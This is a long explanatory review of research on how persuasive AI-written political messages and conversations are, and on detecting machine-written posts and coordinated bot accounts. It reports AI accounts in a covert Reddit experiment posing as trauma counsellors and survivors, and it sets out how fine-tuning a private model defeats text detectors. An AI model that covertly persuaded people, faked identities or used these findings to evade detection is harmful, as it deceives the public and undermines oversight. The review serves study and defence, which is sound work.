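extra effect = 1.26 × ln(size of larger model ÷ size of smaller model)

A tenfold increase in parameters adds about 2.9 points (1.26 × 2.30). Going from 0.7 to 7 billion parameters should therefore add as many points as going from 7 to 70 billion, though the second increase is ten times larger.

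Hackenburg and colleagues describe the leading models as "barely more persuasive" than much smaller ones, which slightly understates the gap. They assumed that the commercial models had at least 300 billion parameters, and by their formula, going from 7 billion to 300 billion adds 4.7 points, almost as much as the average effect of a message. But when they compared models directly, they found no significant difference between Claude 3 Opus and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen1.5-7B. Only about 350 people read messages from each of the smallest models, too few to rule out a gap of a few points.

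Larger models may be more persuasive because they are better at writing legible messages that stay on topic and argue the right side. The researchers gave each message one point for each of these three things. Models that averaged 2 points or fewer persuaded nobody, and once the researchers controlled for this score, size no longer made a significant difference. They did not plan this analysis in advance, and they warn that something else about the larger models might be responsible. Still, the result fits earlier observations that GPT-2 wandered off topic and sometimes argued for the wrong side.

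A human editor can fix all three faults by discarding the bad posts, as Max Weiss did with his Medicaid comments. A model is also less likely to drift off topic in a short post. A small model with an editor might therefore persuade about as well as a large model without one, although this experiment didn't test that combination. Today's small models hardly need an editor, since those with 7 to 13 billion parameters already did about as well as human-written messages that earlier research had found persuasive.

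### Training a small model to persuade

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) moved from single messages to conversations. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, most of them with a model meant to change their minds. The researchers also tried to make two open-weight Llama models more persuasive, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 405 billion.

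The first method was ordinary fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier round. This method, the most similar to training GPT-2 on partisan posts, increased persuasion by an insignificant 0.26 points. Apparently a model can copy the style of persuasive arguments without becoming more persuasive.

The second method used a separate "reward model" to predict how much a reply would change the reader's opinion. At each turn, the Llama model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This method raised the smaller Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9, as large as that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

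Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems this way. That's a fair warning, but the small model relied on a reward model built from GPT-4o, which OpenAI keeps on its own servers. The researchers had trained that reward model on 56,283 conversations with people whose opinions they had measured. Someone with a laptop can run the Llama model but can't easily collect that data. An operator might get by with an open-weight reward model, or with likes and shares in place of measured opinions, but a post can get likes and shares from people who already agree with it.

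The gain also came with a loss of accuracy. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points, while fine-tuning on past conversations had raised it by 4.9. The pattern was stronger in larger models. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to argue with facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

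The errors seem to be a by-product of making more claims. The most persuasive conversations contained the most statements that a reader could check, and each extra statement was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But when the researchers told the large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. A propagandist can therefore persuade people without lying, and fact-checkers will find that much of the persuasive material is true.

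### Why a conversation differs from a post

These conversations gave the model advantages that a post lacks. They lasted nine minutes on average, and a participant who doubted that a fuel tax would cut pollution could say so, so the model would answer that doubt instead of guessing at it. In the same experiments, some people read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to the model. Conversations were more persuasive than messages, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5.

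In Argyle (2025), all four kinds of AI message changed attitudes, but interaction and messages tailored to the reader did not do much better than one generic message. This conflicts less than it seems to with the finding that conversations persuade more than single messages. If a conversation is 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive, a message still has about two-thirds of its effect, and a smaller experiment could miss the difference. Tailoring also added less than a point in the British experiments.

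Experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that conversations with language models change beliefs mainly through facts and counter-arguments. In *Just the Facts* (2026), models that could use them reduced belief in conspiracies by 12 to 14 points on average, even without instructions to persuade. Models told to persuade without evidence were much less effective. Telling a model to be brief cut the conversation from 1,226 words to 588 without detectably weakening the effect.

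This suggests that tweets are poorly suited to persuasion. Even a brief conversation in that experiment contained about 18 separate claims, whereas a tweet has room for one or two. None of these experiments measured the effect of a single short post, but it is presumably smaller than the 5.77 points for a 200-word message in a survey, and that effect would also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the original change remained.

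Newer results widen the gap between conversations and posts. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that seven leading models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human opponents who included world-champion debaters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on what people did as well as on what they thought. All three studies relied on people who agreed to take part and then paid attention.

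### Persuasion outside the survey

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that attention. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single, openly persuasive conversation.

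On a yes-or-no question about the policy, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 1 percentage point, while the one open conversation moved it by 21. On a finer scale, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how much people's opinions normally differ. The open conversation was at least ten times as effective by either measure.

The covert version was probably weak because the chatbot had to wait for its user to mention the policy, not because it was secret. People do not often ask a chatbot about economic policy, so the experiment compared a full argument with occasional brief ones. This makes it a better guide to social media, where people also see political arguments briefly while doing something else. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force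 anyone to sit through an argument. The same is true of a stranger's post on social media.

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers covertly used AI accounts to try to persuade users of ChangeMyView, the Reddit community that also supplied Olejnik's discussions, without their consent. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the 1,532 surviving comments. To tailor some replies, the researchers had other models guess a user's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. The accounts claimed personal identities in 43 per cent of comments, and some posed as trauma counsellors or survivors.

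The team told the moderators about the experiment only after it had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", Reddit banned the accounts, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The objection is understandable, because people had come to reconsider their opinions with other people, and some of them may have weighed testimony from an invented survivor.

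The experiment is weak evidence of persuasion. It measured changed opinions only by the "delta", a mark that users award to a reply that has changed their view, and publicly reported totals run from 6 to 12 per account. Users may award a delta for a small concession, and it doesn't show what they believe a week later. People who post on ChangeMyView have also asked for counter-arguments, so they are probably easier to persuade than most people online. The published archive doesn't show which comments used personal information, so nobody can use it to check whether the profiling helped. The team also used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the largest Llama model rather than small models. These wrote 16 replies to each post, and another model chose the best.

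In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) surveys the experiments and concludes that their effects have not carried over to the real world. The absence of visible cases is some evidence for this, but a successful covert campaign would stay hidden, and a 1-point change would be hard to see in ordinary polls. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is stronger evidence, because they knew exactly who had received the covert arguments.

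### From one reader to an electorate

A persuasive post has no effect on people who never read it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Survey experiments mostly measure acceptance. The following example combines the two, using invented shares for an electorate of a million.

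| Step | Share who get this far | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The post appears in their feed | 20% | 200,000 |
| They read it | 25% | 50,000 |
| They are open to changing their minds | 30% | 15,000 |
| The post changes their minds | 10% | 1,500 |
| The change lasts a month | 40% | 600 |

The operation reached a fifth of the electorate and changed 600 people's minds, or 0.06 per cent. The result is so small because it is the product of five shares, though none of them is especially small on its own.

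It is easy to count the persuadable share twice in this calculation. A survey experiment on the post in the table would find an effect of 3 percentage points, because 10 per cent of the 30 per cent who are persuadable is 3 per cent of all readers. That figure already includes the readers who cannot be persuaded, so multiplying it by the 50,000 readers gives the same 1,500 without using the persuadable share again.

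The Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign shows how unevenly political posts can reach people. Eady and colleagues estimated that 32 million American Twitter users had at least one of the agency's posts in their feeds. But 10 per cent of the people in their sample received 98 per cent of the exposure, and the other 90 per cent had about ten of the posts each over about eight months. Probably few of the people exposed could have been persuaded, since strong Republicans, who mostly backed Trump already, had about nine times as many of the posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

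The researchers compared the candidate each person preferred in April 2016 with the person's actual vote in November. They estimate that exposure changed the vote for Trump by −0.18 percentage points, slightly in Hillary Clinton's favour, with a plausible range from −1.15 to 0.78. The top of that range exceeds Trump's winning margins in Wisconsin (0.77 points) and Michigan (about 0.2), so the researchers can't quite rule out an effect large enough to matter in the closest states.

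Eady and colleagues did not assign exposure to the Russian posts at random, so something else that happened to the heavily exposed users during the campaign could have hidden an effect. Also, for nearly all the political attitudes they measured, they could rule out only effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations. That is about six times the effect of eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot, so they would have missed a change as small as the one the chatbot produced.

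### Faked majorities and other aims

Some people accept that a single post persuades hardly anyone but argue that many posts together do persuade people, because people are influenced by what others seem to think. Language models would suit this strategy well, since they can word the same opinion in many different ways. The argument assumes both that an operation can make an opinion look more popular than it is and that people who see this change their own opinion.

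How much fake comments change apparent support depends on the size of the real discussion. Suppose a thread on a local news site has 20 comments about a new housing estate, 8 of them in favour. An operation that adds 15 favourable comments raises apparent support from 40 to 66 per cent. In a thread of 2,000 comments with the same balance, those 15 would raise it to only 40.4 per cent, and reaching 66 per cent would take 1,500. Weiss was able to write more than half of the comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan because the public had sent so few. On Twitter, posts from news media and politicians far outnumbered the Internet Research Agency's in the average feed.

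The best-known support for the second part comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the 1950s he asked people to compare the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. People went along with the group about a third of the time. They conformed much less often when even one actor gave the right answer, and many who had gone along said later that they had not believed the group's answer. Asch's groups were influential because they were unanimous, which is rare on open platforms. His results also suggest that a fake crowd may change what people are willing to say more than what they think.

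No experiment described here tests the effect of machine-written posts that appear to come from many people. Goldstein and colleagues list the effect of hearing the same point from several sources as a question for future research. The closest real-world case is the most exposed 1 per cent of users in the Twitter study, who had roughly 130 Russian posts a day in their feeds. If the number of posts were enough to change opinions, theirs should have changed, but there were only about 15 of these users and most were already committed Republicans. A proper test would show some people ten posts under ten names and others the same ten posts under one name, so that any difference between the groups would come from the apparent number of authors.

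The evidence on hardening is a little better. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, researchers had a model try to strengthen some people's views and weaken others' through conversation. The conversations made people less confident in their beliefs for up to 21 days but never more confident. A feed full of agreeable posts may work differently from a conversation. The Twitter study's finding on polarisation does not settle the question either, because Eady and colleagues measured how far apart people placed Clinton and Trump on the issues. That measure would have missed people who kept the same views but held them more fiercely.

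None of these studies measured exhaustion directly. The Twitter study comes closest, because one of its measures counted people who abandoned their candidate for a third party or stayed home, as a disheartened Clinton supporter might. On that measure too, the estimated effect of the Russian posts favoured Clinton by 0.4 points.

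## Detecting a machine-written post from its text

Readers do little better than chance at telling whether a person or a machine wrote a short post, but a program can measure patterns that readers overlook. A detector scores how likely a text is to be machine-written and flags it if the score is above a threshold chosen by the operator. A good detector would be useful even if each fake post persuaded almost nobody, because an agency could remove large numbers of fake comments without reading them all.

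Unless a developer has hidden a watermark (a statistical pattern) in its model's text, a detector must rely on the words alone. Some researchers score how predictable the words are to a language model, and others train a classifier on examples of human and machine writing.

### Scoring how predictable the words are

A language model mostly writes tokens to which it gives a high probability, whereas people often choose words to which a model would give a low one. In the earlier example, a model gave "high" a probability of 70 per cent after "Taxes in this country are too". A person might instead write "sneaky", which the same model might give a probability of 0.1 per cent and rank 400th on its list of possible next tokens. A likelihood score averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole text. The logarithm is −0.36 for "high" and −6.91 for "sneaky", so a few improbable words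 lower the average a lot. A rank score averages the tokens' positions on the list instead. High probabilities and positions near the top of the list suggest that a machine wrote the text.

Both scores confuse an unusual writer with an unusual subject. A post about a zoning appeal in Boise will surprise a model more than a post wishing everyone a good morning, whoever wrote it. Fast-DetectGPT, a more recent method, corrects for this by comparing the text with what the model might have written in its place. At every position it keeps the preceding words fixed and works out how probable the model's other choices would have been on average:

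score = (log-probability of the text − average log-probability of the alternatives) ÷ typical spread of the alternatives

Suppose a text has a log-probability of −50, and the alternatives average −62 with a spread of 8. The score is (−50 − (−62)) ÷ 8 = 1.5, which suggests that a machine wrote the text. If a person's post on the same subject had a log-probability of −66 and the same alternatives, it would score −0.5.

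Binoculars, another recent method, makes a similar correction with two models. It compares a text's perplexity with a "cross-perplexity" between the models, according to *CrisisFake* (2026), a test of detectors on posts about disasters. The cross-perplexity measures how surprising one model's predictions are when scored by the other, so it rises when the subject makes the next word hard to predict. Here is an example with invented numbers, using the logarithm of each perplexity.

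| Post | Surprise at the actual words | Surprise expected in that context | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a person, everyday subject | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| By a machine, everyday subject | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| By a machine, unusual subject | 3.2 | 4.0 | 0.80 |

The machine's post on the unusual subject would look more human than the person's post if judged by perplexity alone. But the ratio is the same for both machine posts and higher for the person's.

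None of these methods requires labelled examples, although a defender needs some similar text to set a threshold. Likelihood, rank and Fast-DetectGPT work best when the defender can measure probabilities with the model that wrote the text. Binoculars uses two freely available models and doesn't need the generator.

Fine-tuning makes all of these detection methods less reliable. The earlier example, "Cut taxes now!", had a perplexity of about 3.8 under the fine-tuned model but about 15 under the original. An operator will keep the fine-tuned model private, and a defender who uses the original instead will measure about 15 and may well conclude that a person wrote the post.

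### Training a classifier

A trained classifier starts from a pre-trained language model, often RoBERTa, which reads a whole text at once and is better suited to analysing text than writing it. Engineers add a final layer that outputs a number between 0 and 1, then fine-tune the model on thousands of texts labelled "human" or "machine" so that it outputs numbers closer to 0 for human texts and closer to 1 for machine texts.

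This approach requires plenty of the generator's output but not its probabilities. However, the classifier will use any difference between the two sets of texts, including accidental ones. If the human posts came from hashtag searches and the machine posts did not, the classifier can score well by counting hashtags. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) guarded against one such shortcut by replacing the long dashes and curly quotation marks in their machine-written posts with plain ones, except where the imitated user habitually used them.

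### Why short posts give little signal

The absence of very unlikely words can partly identify a machine's text. Zellers and colleagues found that when a model samples from all possible tokens, it occasionally picks a strange one, and the text then drifts further from normal English as it gets longer. People who generate text therefore usually restrict the model to its most probable tokens.

Preventing a model from choosing its least likely tokens leaves a trace that is easier to detect in long texts than in short ones. Suppose the model may use only the tokens that make up the top 95 per cent of its probability, while a person goes outside that range for one token in twenty. The chance that a person's text stays within the range throughout is 0.95 raised to the power of the number of tokens. For a 300-token article, that is about one in five million, so an article that never leaves the range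 is almost certainly machine-written. But about 21 per cent of human-written 30-token posts would also stay within it.

Averages are also less reliable in short texts. Suppose a machine's tokens are on average 0.3 less surprising than a person's, and single tokens in either kind of text vary by about 2. Over 30 tokens, the average varies by chance by 2 ÷ √30 = 0.37, which is more than the 0.3 difference between the two kinds of text. Over 300 tokens, the chance variation falls to 0.12.

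Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen machine-written text higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.0. If the scores follow bell curves, the detector in this example has an AUC of about 0.72 on the short posts and 0.97 on the long texts.

Trokhymovych and colleagues measured the effect of length on real and imitation messages from Reddit and the messaging service Telegram.

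| Detector (AUC) | Up to 50 characters | 50 to 150 characters | Over 150 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa classifier trained on the same generators | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Length affected the classifier much less, which was trained on similar messages from the same models. Short messages are therefore a serious problem mainly for defenders who know nothing about the generator.

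An experiment with even shorter texts supports this. In *Identifying Automatically Generated Headlines using Transformers*, Maronikolakis, Schütze and Stevenson (2021) fine-tuned GPT-2 on headlines from the Australian Broadcasting Corporation and trained classifiers to recognise the headlines it generated, which averaged seven words. They trained the classifiers on headlines from 2015 and tested them on headlines from 2016 and 2017. The best classifier was right 85.7 per cent of the time, whereas 124 students and staff at a British university were right 50.4 per cent of the time.

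The classifier's score is less impressive than it looks. Maronikolakis and colleagues collected almost three generated headlines for every real one. If the test set had the same mix, a program that labelled every headline machine-written would have scored about 74 per cent. Some of the generated headlines also broke off mid-phrase, and an operator could easily filter those out.

### The first detectors

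In 2019, Zellers and colleagues tested how well Grover, their news-writing model, could recognise its own articles. They trained several classifiers on 5,000 real articles and 5,000 written by the largest version of Grover. The version of Grover adapted for detection was right 92 per cent of the time, and the best other classifier was right 73 per cent of the time. They concluded that Grover was the best defence against its own articles, because a model built in the same way as the generator is best able to detect the cutoff below which the generator excluded unlikely words.

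They used this result to argue for releasing powerful generators to researchers. But accuracy fell below 81 per cent when the generator was larger than the detecting version of Grover. When the defender had only a few examples from the generator, a classifier trained on those alone was right about half the time. Adding thousands of articles by a weaker Grover model raised that to around 78 per cent. OpenAI's engineers also found that a RoBERTa classifier detected GPT-2's text better than a classifier built from GPT-2 itself, so the best detector of a model's text isn't always built from that model.

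CTEC, the research centre that had fine-tuned GPT-2 models on extremist writings, ran a small sample of their output through Grover's public website. Zellers and colleagues had reported that Grover could recognise the largest GPT-2's news stories with 96 per cent accuracy. Grover labelled only a small share of the fine-tuned models' texts as machine-written, though it labelled nearly all the human texts correctly.

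CTEC researchers argued that if a detector almost never flags human writing, then even 1 or 2 per cent of an organisation's texts being flagged as machine-written would be grounds for suspicion. But this depends on how often the detector wrongly flags human text. If an organisation publishes 1,000 texts and the detector flags 20, that is strong evidence when the detector wrongly flags one human text in 1,000, because only one flag would be expected by chance. If it wrongly flags one in 50, 20 flags would be expected even if people wrote every text. A small test of the detector can't distinguish between those two rates.

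FireEye ran a similar test with OpenAI's RoBERTa detector. Tully and Foster found that it separated ordinary GPT-2 output from the web pages GPT-2 had learned from with over 97 per cent accuracy. Accuracy fell to about 78 per cent on posts from their fine-tuned imitation of the Internet Research Agency. These posts were also much shorter than the ordinary output, although people often attribute the drop to fine-tuning. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector passed 90 per cent accuracy only at around 100 tokens, which is longer than most tweets. Tully and Foster acknowledged that they had not separated the effects of length and training data.

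*TweepFake* (Fagni, Falchi and colleagues, 2020) tested 13 detectors on tweets that bots had actually posted. The dataset had 25,572 tweets, half from 23 bots that openly imitated people and half from the 17 people they imitated. The best detector was again a RoBERTa classifier, with 89.6 per cent accuracy. Simpler programs that only counted words reached about 80 per cent.

The high score is due in large part to tweets from older programs. GPT-2 wrote only 29 per cent of the bots' tweets. Most of the others came from cruder programs, including one that chose each word only from those that had followed the previous word in its training text. Nearly all the detectors caught the cruder programs' tweets easily but had trouble with GPT-2's. The best at catching GPT-2's tweets was a small network that read text letter by letter, and Fagni and colleagues could only guess why. The detectors also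 appear to have been trained on other tweets by the same 23 bots, an advantage that a platform facing a new operation would not have.

### Fine-tuned models against today's detectors

Dawkins and colleagues ran the fullest test of posts from fine-tuned models. They assumed a competent operator who has a topic and a side to take, spends a little money on fine-tuning, and keeps the resulting model private. They generated 505,159 posts on eleven contested topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, using four models and fine-tuned versions of each. For comparison, they took 1,000 human tweets on each topic from before March 2022, to reduce the chance that a machine had written any of them.

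They first tested the most favourable case for the defender, training a RoBERTa classifier on posts from the same model it had to detect. They then tried ready-made detectors, including GPTZero, a commercial service. The table shows accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine posts, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The fine-tuned models are those trained on 2,000 tweets.

| Generator | Classifier trained on its output | GPTZero | Binoculars, ready-made |
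|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 99.0% | 82.2% | 64.5% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 83.8% | 49.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 99.2% | 91.2% | 73.7% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 80.3% | 49.9% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.7% | 97.1% | 68.2% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 74.1% | 49.9% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 94.5% | 56.9% |
| The same, fine-tuned | 71.6% | 49.4% | 49.9% |

GPTZero caught nearly all the plain GPT-4o posts but did no better than chance on the fine-tuned ones. No ready-made detector scored above 61 per cent on any fine-tuned model. OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector, trained on GPT-2's output, was right only 38 per cent of the time on plain GPT-4o posts, worse than chance. It may have learned to associate machines with GPT-2's clumsy writing, whereas GPT-4o writes more tidily than most people on Twitter.

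The classifier trained on the generator's own output still did better than chance, so the fine-tuned posts differed from human ones. Some of the difference may be accidental, such as the fine-tuned GPT-4o's sparing use of hashtags. If the classifier relied on this, a real operation's posts could be harder to detect than the 71.6 per cent result suggests.

Instructions to the models mattered less than fine-tuning, but asking for repeated paraphrases surprisingly made the text easier to detect. Some earlier test collections consist of human posts that a model has paraphrased several times, on the theory that each round moves the text further from the original. The trained classifier detected human tweets paraphrased once by GPT-4o with 90.0 per cent accuracy and those paraphrased three times with 94.0 per cent, presumably because each round added more of the model's own style. Such collections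 are therefore an easier test for detectors than posts from a fine-tuned model.

Dawkins and colleagues also tested whether people could catch what the software missed. They recruited 250 people on Mechanical Turk for two studies, one using tweets from plain GPT-4o and the other using tweets from the fine-tuned version. After the researchers removed unreliable answers, average accuracy was 61.2 per cent for the plain model and 53.9 per cent for the fine-tuned one. People did much worse than a classifier trained on the right samples, but about as well as the ready-made detectors.

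### Knowing something similar to the generator

A defender will often have an idea of how an operation works without having its model. To imitate this, Dawkins and colleagues used "sister" models, which started from the same base model as the operation's and were trained on the same collection of tweets, but on a different number of them (800 instead of 2,000, or 2,000 instead of 800).

Classifiers were 2.5 to 9 percentage points less accurate when trained on a sister model's posts. Accuracy for the smallest Llama, for example, fell from 86.4 to 78.2 per cent. Classifiers trained on the plain model's posts were almost useless on the fine-tuned versions, with accuracy between 50 and 56 per cent.

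Fast-DetectGPT was just as fragile. Its AUC for the 8-billion-parameter Llama fine-tuned on 2,000 tweets was 0.80 when the researchers measured probabilities with the generator itself, 0.69 with the plain Llama and 0.67 with the sister. The plain model was a better stand-in than the sister in three of the four Llama comparisons, although the sister was trained on much the same tweets. For the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, whose probabilities OpenAI doesn't provide, no stand-in gave an AUC above 0.56.

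Dawkins and colleagues conclude that these methods cannot work while the exact fine-tuned model stays private. That seems right for Fast-DetectGPT on GPT-4o, but too strong for classifiers. Classifiers trained on a sister model's posts were still right 67 to 78 per cent of the time, well above guessing. But the sister models shared their base model, training tweets and instructions for writing posts, all of which a real defender would have to guess.

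### Why another study found that detection still works

Pagan and colleagues seem to have reached the opposite conclusion. They found that replies from nine open-weight models remained easy to distinguish from human ones even after the researchers tried to make them as realistic as possible. They reported that their classifier, built on RoBERTa's predecessor BERT, was 70 to 80 per cent accurate. When the models had only a description of the user to imitate, its accuracy was always at least 85 per cent.

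Style explains much of the remaining gap. The replies differed from people's in toxicity, average word length and how often they expressed positive emotion. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion. The researchers also had each model write 20 replies to the same post and used a second program to pick the one most likely to pass as human. This typically lowered the classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but never to 50 per cent, the level at which the replies would be indistinguishable from people's.

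The two studies found similar accuracy: the 71.6 per cent that Dawkins and colleagues measured for fine-tuned GPT-4o is within the range that Pagan and colleagues report. One team emphasised how far accuracy had fallen from 99.9 per cent, and the other how far it remained above 50 per cent. Both teams trained their classifiers on output from the model whose posts they were trying to detect. Pagan and colleagues didn't test detection without those samples, so their findings don't contradict the near-chance results for ready-made detectors.

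The choice of models may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about fine-tuning. Pagan and colleagues found that it helped mainly assistants, and all four models that Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned were assistants.

*The Silicon Society Cookbook* reports a result that fits this explanation. A classifier trained to separate real social media threads from simulated ones recognised threads by an assistant version of Qwen 99.99 per cent of the time before the model was fine-tuned and 95.3 per cent afterwards. The drop was small, but a thread contains several messages and so gives a classifier more evidence than a single post.

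A defender with samples of an operation's text can therefore expect to do better than chance, even against fine-tuned models, but those samples are hard to get. Zellers and colleagues pointed out that a platform obtains examples whenever it blocks an account but has few from new accounts. Fine-tuning is also cheap enough that an operator could replace the model after each round of blocking.

### Building an imitator to train on

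A defender who has no samples of an adversary's posts can try to generate some. Trokhymovych and colleagues had language models impersonate real users from 36 Reddit communities and Telegram channels in 17 languages. One model wrote a short description of each user from their old messages. Another model received that description and a real discussion, sometimes with five similar discussions the user had joined before, and wrote a reply at the point where the user had replied. This produced 263,594 pairs of real and imitation messages.

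A RoBERTa classifier trained on these pairs had an AUC of 0.97 on messages by users it had not seen. The researchers then tried it on Fox8-23, a collection of posts by real Twitter bots that had posted messages revealing their use of AI.

| Detector (AUC) | Imitation messages | Real bots' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| OSM-Det, an earlier social media classifier | 0.60 | 0.62 |
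| RoBERTa, trained on the imitations | 0.97 | 0.71 |

Two other classifiers trained on the same imitations scored 0.72 on the real bots, which is clearly better than the alternatives but far below 0.97. The result shows that a defender can learn something useful about an unknown generator by imitating its task. OSM-Det's score fell further, from 0.999 on the kind of text its makers trained it on. A detector's score on its own test data is a very poor guide to how it will do on an operation its makers have never seen.

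Even 0.72 may be optimistic for posts written today. The bots in Fox8-23 used older models and were run carelessly enough to reveal that they were bots. Trokhymovych and colleagues also found that text was harder to detect when it came from larger models or from models given the user's earlier discussions.

None of their training messages came from fine-tuned models. They expected operators to avoid fine-tuning at scale because it takes far more resources than prompting. Fine-tuning a separate model for every impersonated user may take that much, but fine-tuning one model for a general social media style, as Dawkins and colleagues did, does not.

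### What a flag is worth

Most of these tests use about as many machine posts as human ones. On a real platform machine posts may be rare, and a detector, like a suspicious reader, can then flag more human posts than machine ones. If 1 per cent of posts are machine-written, a detector that catches 70 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of human posts will flag about seven human posts for every machine post.

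| Author | Posts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1,000 | 700 |
| Person | 99,000 | 4,950 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,650 |

Only 700 of the 5,650 flagged posts, or about 12 per cent, are machine-written. A moderator who deleted them all would remove about seven human posts for every machine one. For at least half the flags to be right, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.7 per cent of human posts. Overall accuracy is misleading here, because a detector that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time.

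This example also assumes a better detector than any tested on the real bots. If the scores of human and machine posts follow bell curves of equal width, catching 70 per cent of machine posts while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of human posts requires an AUC of about 0.94. The best result on the real bots was 0.72. At that AUC and the same false-alarm rate, a detector would catch only about 21 per cent of machine posts, and about 4 per cent of the posts it flagged would be machine-written.

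A detector's flags are more likely to be right when a larger share of the posts it checks are machine-written. If the detector in the table performed as well on the comments about Idaho's Medicaid plan, more than half of which were machine-written, about 95 per cent of its flags would be right. The detector would be much more useful to an official who already suspects that someone has flooded a consultation than to a platform scanning every post.

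Dawkins and colleagues warn that detectors may wrongly flag some demographic groups, and people with different language skills, more often than others. Non-native writers are an obvious worry because they may stick to common words and familiar phrases, which likelihood-based detectors count as signs of machine writing. A Polish commenter who writes about American politics in careful English could look more suspicious than a fine-tuned model that swears and misspells.

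OpenAI withdrew a later detector of its own because it couldn't reliably tell human from machine text. Trokhymovych and colleagues, who published their own detector, say that nobody should use it to ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any punishment. Averaging the scores of all an account's posts would cancel out much of the random error, but not any bias against the owner's writing style.

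## Detecting accounts and networks instead of single posts

Astroturfing deceives people about who is speaking, so it makes more sense to check whether an account, or a group of accounts, is what it claims to be than to check whether a model wrote its posts. Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would be a poor tool here, because it would clear fifty accounts posing as nurses if one man had typed all their posts.

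Machine-written text is weak evidence of a fake account. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 9,112 accounts that had posted it, checked 100 by hand, and judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting or sharing ChatGPT's output.

Accounts also give an investigator more evidence than single posts do. A post may have only thirty tokens, while an account has a creation date, a list of followers and perhaps hundreds of timestamped posts. A group of accounts provides even more evidence, because someone who runs fifty of them has to keep them from resembling one another to avoid detection.

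Detection is difficult because real people coordinate too. If a trade union emails its members a link, hundreds of them may post it within the hour. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that not all coordination is manipulation. Researchers use the term "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" for accounts that act together while misleading people about who is behind them, but the coordination is much easier to measure than the deception.

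### Pooling an account's posts

The simplest way to judge an account is to run a text detector on all its posts and average the scores. Averaging leaves the typical gap between bots and people unchanged but shrinks the random variation around it. If the scores follow bell curves and the errors on different posts are independent, then for n posts:

AUC of the average = Φ(√n × z)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is the value for which Φ(z) equals the AUC for a single post. The best single-post AUC on real bots was 0.72, which makes z about 0.58. For 20 posts, √20 × 0.58 is about 2.6, so the AUC rises to 0.995.

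But one account's posts have the same author, so the errors in their scores aren't independent. Every post by a retired lawyer who writes tidy, formal sentences may look machine-written, and averaging the scores of twenty of them won't correct the mistake. The table shows the effect if such lasting differences between accounts make up just 5 per cent of the variation in scores.

| Posts averaged | AUC with independent errors | AUC with 5 per cent of the variation tied to the account |
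|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.995 | 0.97 |
| 100 | over 0.999 | 0.99 |

The measured results closely resemble the last column. Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged their classifiers' scores for each account in Fox8-23, the collection of real Twitter bots. The best classifier reached an AUC of about 0.97 with 20 posts per account and 0.989 with all the posts available. The 5 per cent is only an assumption that happens to fit, but it shows that even a little shared error can limit the gain from averaging.

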